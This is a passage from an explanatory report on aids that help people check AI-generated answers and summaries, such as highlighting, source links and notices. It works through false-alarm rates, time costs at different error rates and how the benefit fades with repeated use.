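Reviewers may also start to ignore all the software's warnings if most of them are false. If 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and the software highlights 16 of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones, it marks 65 statements. Of these, 49, or about three in four, are correct.

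### What checking costs, and how long the benefit lasts

Aids save time only if they make checking easier. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the paragraphs made checking easier by replacing a longer search. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, the links gave people more to read, and added about 11 seconds to each right answer and 30 seconds to each wrong one.

Whether the links are worthwhile depends on the error rate. When shown without explanations, they led people to reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers. When half of the answers were wrong, people spent about 7 more minutes for each additional error they caught. If only 2 per cent were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would spend about 98 minutes per additional error. An uncaught error wastes almost exactly that much time in the earlier examples, so catching errors would barely make up for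 the time spent checking.

The links also made people reject fewer right answers, by about 6 percentage points. In 1,000 answers with a 2 per cent error rate, the links would prevent about 61 needless rejections but help people catch only two more errors. When errors are rare, a source may therefore help most by reassuring people that a right answer is right. These participants were answering unusually deceptive questions, and the benefit would be smaller for people who rejected fewer right answers to begin with.

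Most of these trials are also too short to show what happens when people see the same aid every day. Participants in the online experiments finished in about an hour or less, and the median time was no more than about 20 minutes in the experiments on uncertain wording, on sources and explanations, and on the ChatGPT notice. People may pay attention to a notice or question only because it is new. A reviewer who handles 200 summaries a month may stop reading the notice or learn which answer gets past a forcing function fastest.

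In the Accenture experiment, which comes closest to testing repeated use, the benefit of highlighting fell from about 24 per cent on the first summary to about 9 per cent on the second. The participants may have started to ignore the highlighting, or the second summary may have contained errors that were harder to fix. People with plain text may also have become more careful after the first summary. Two summaries are too few to show which of these explanations is right.
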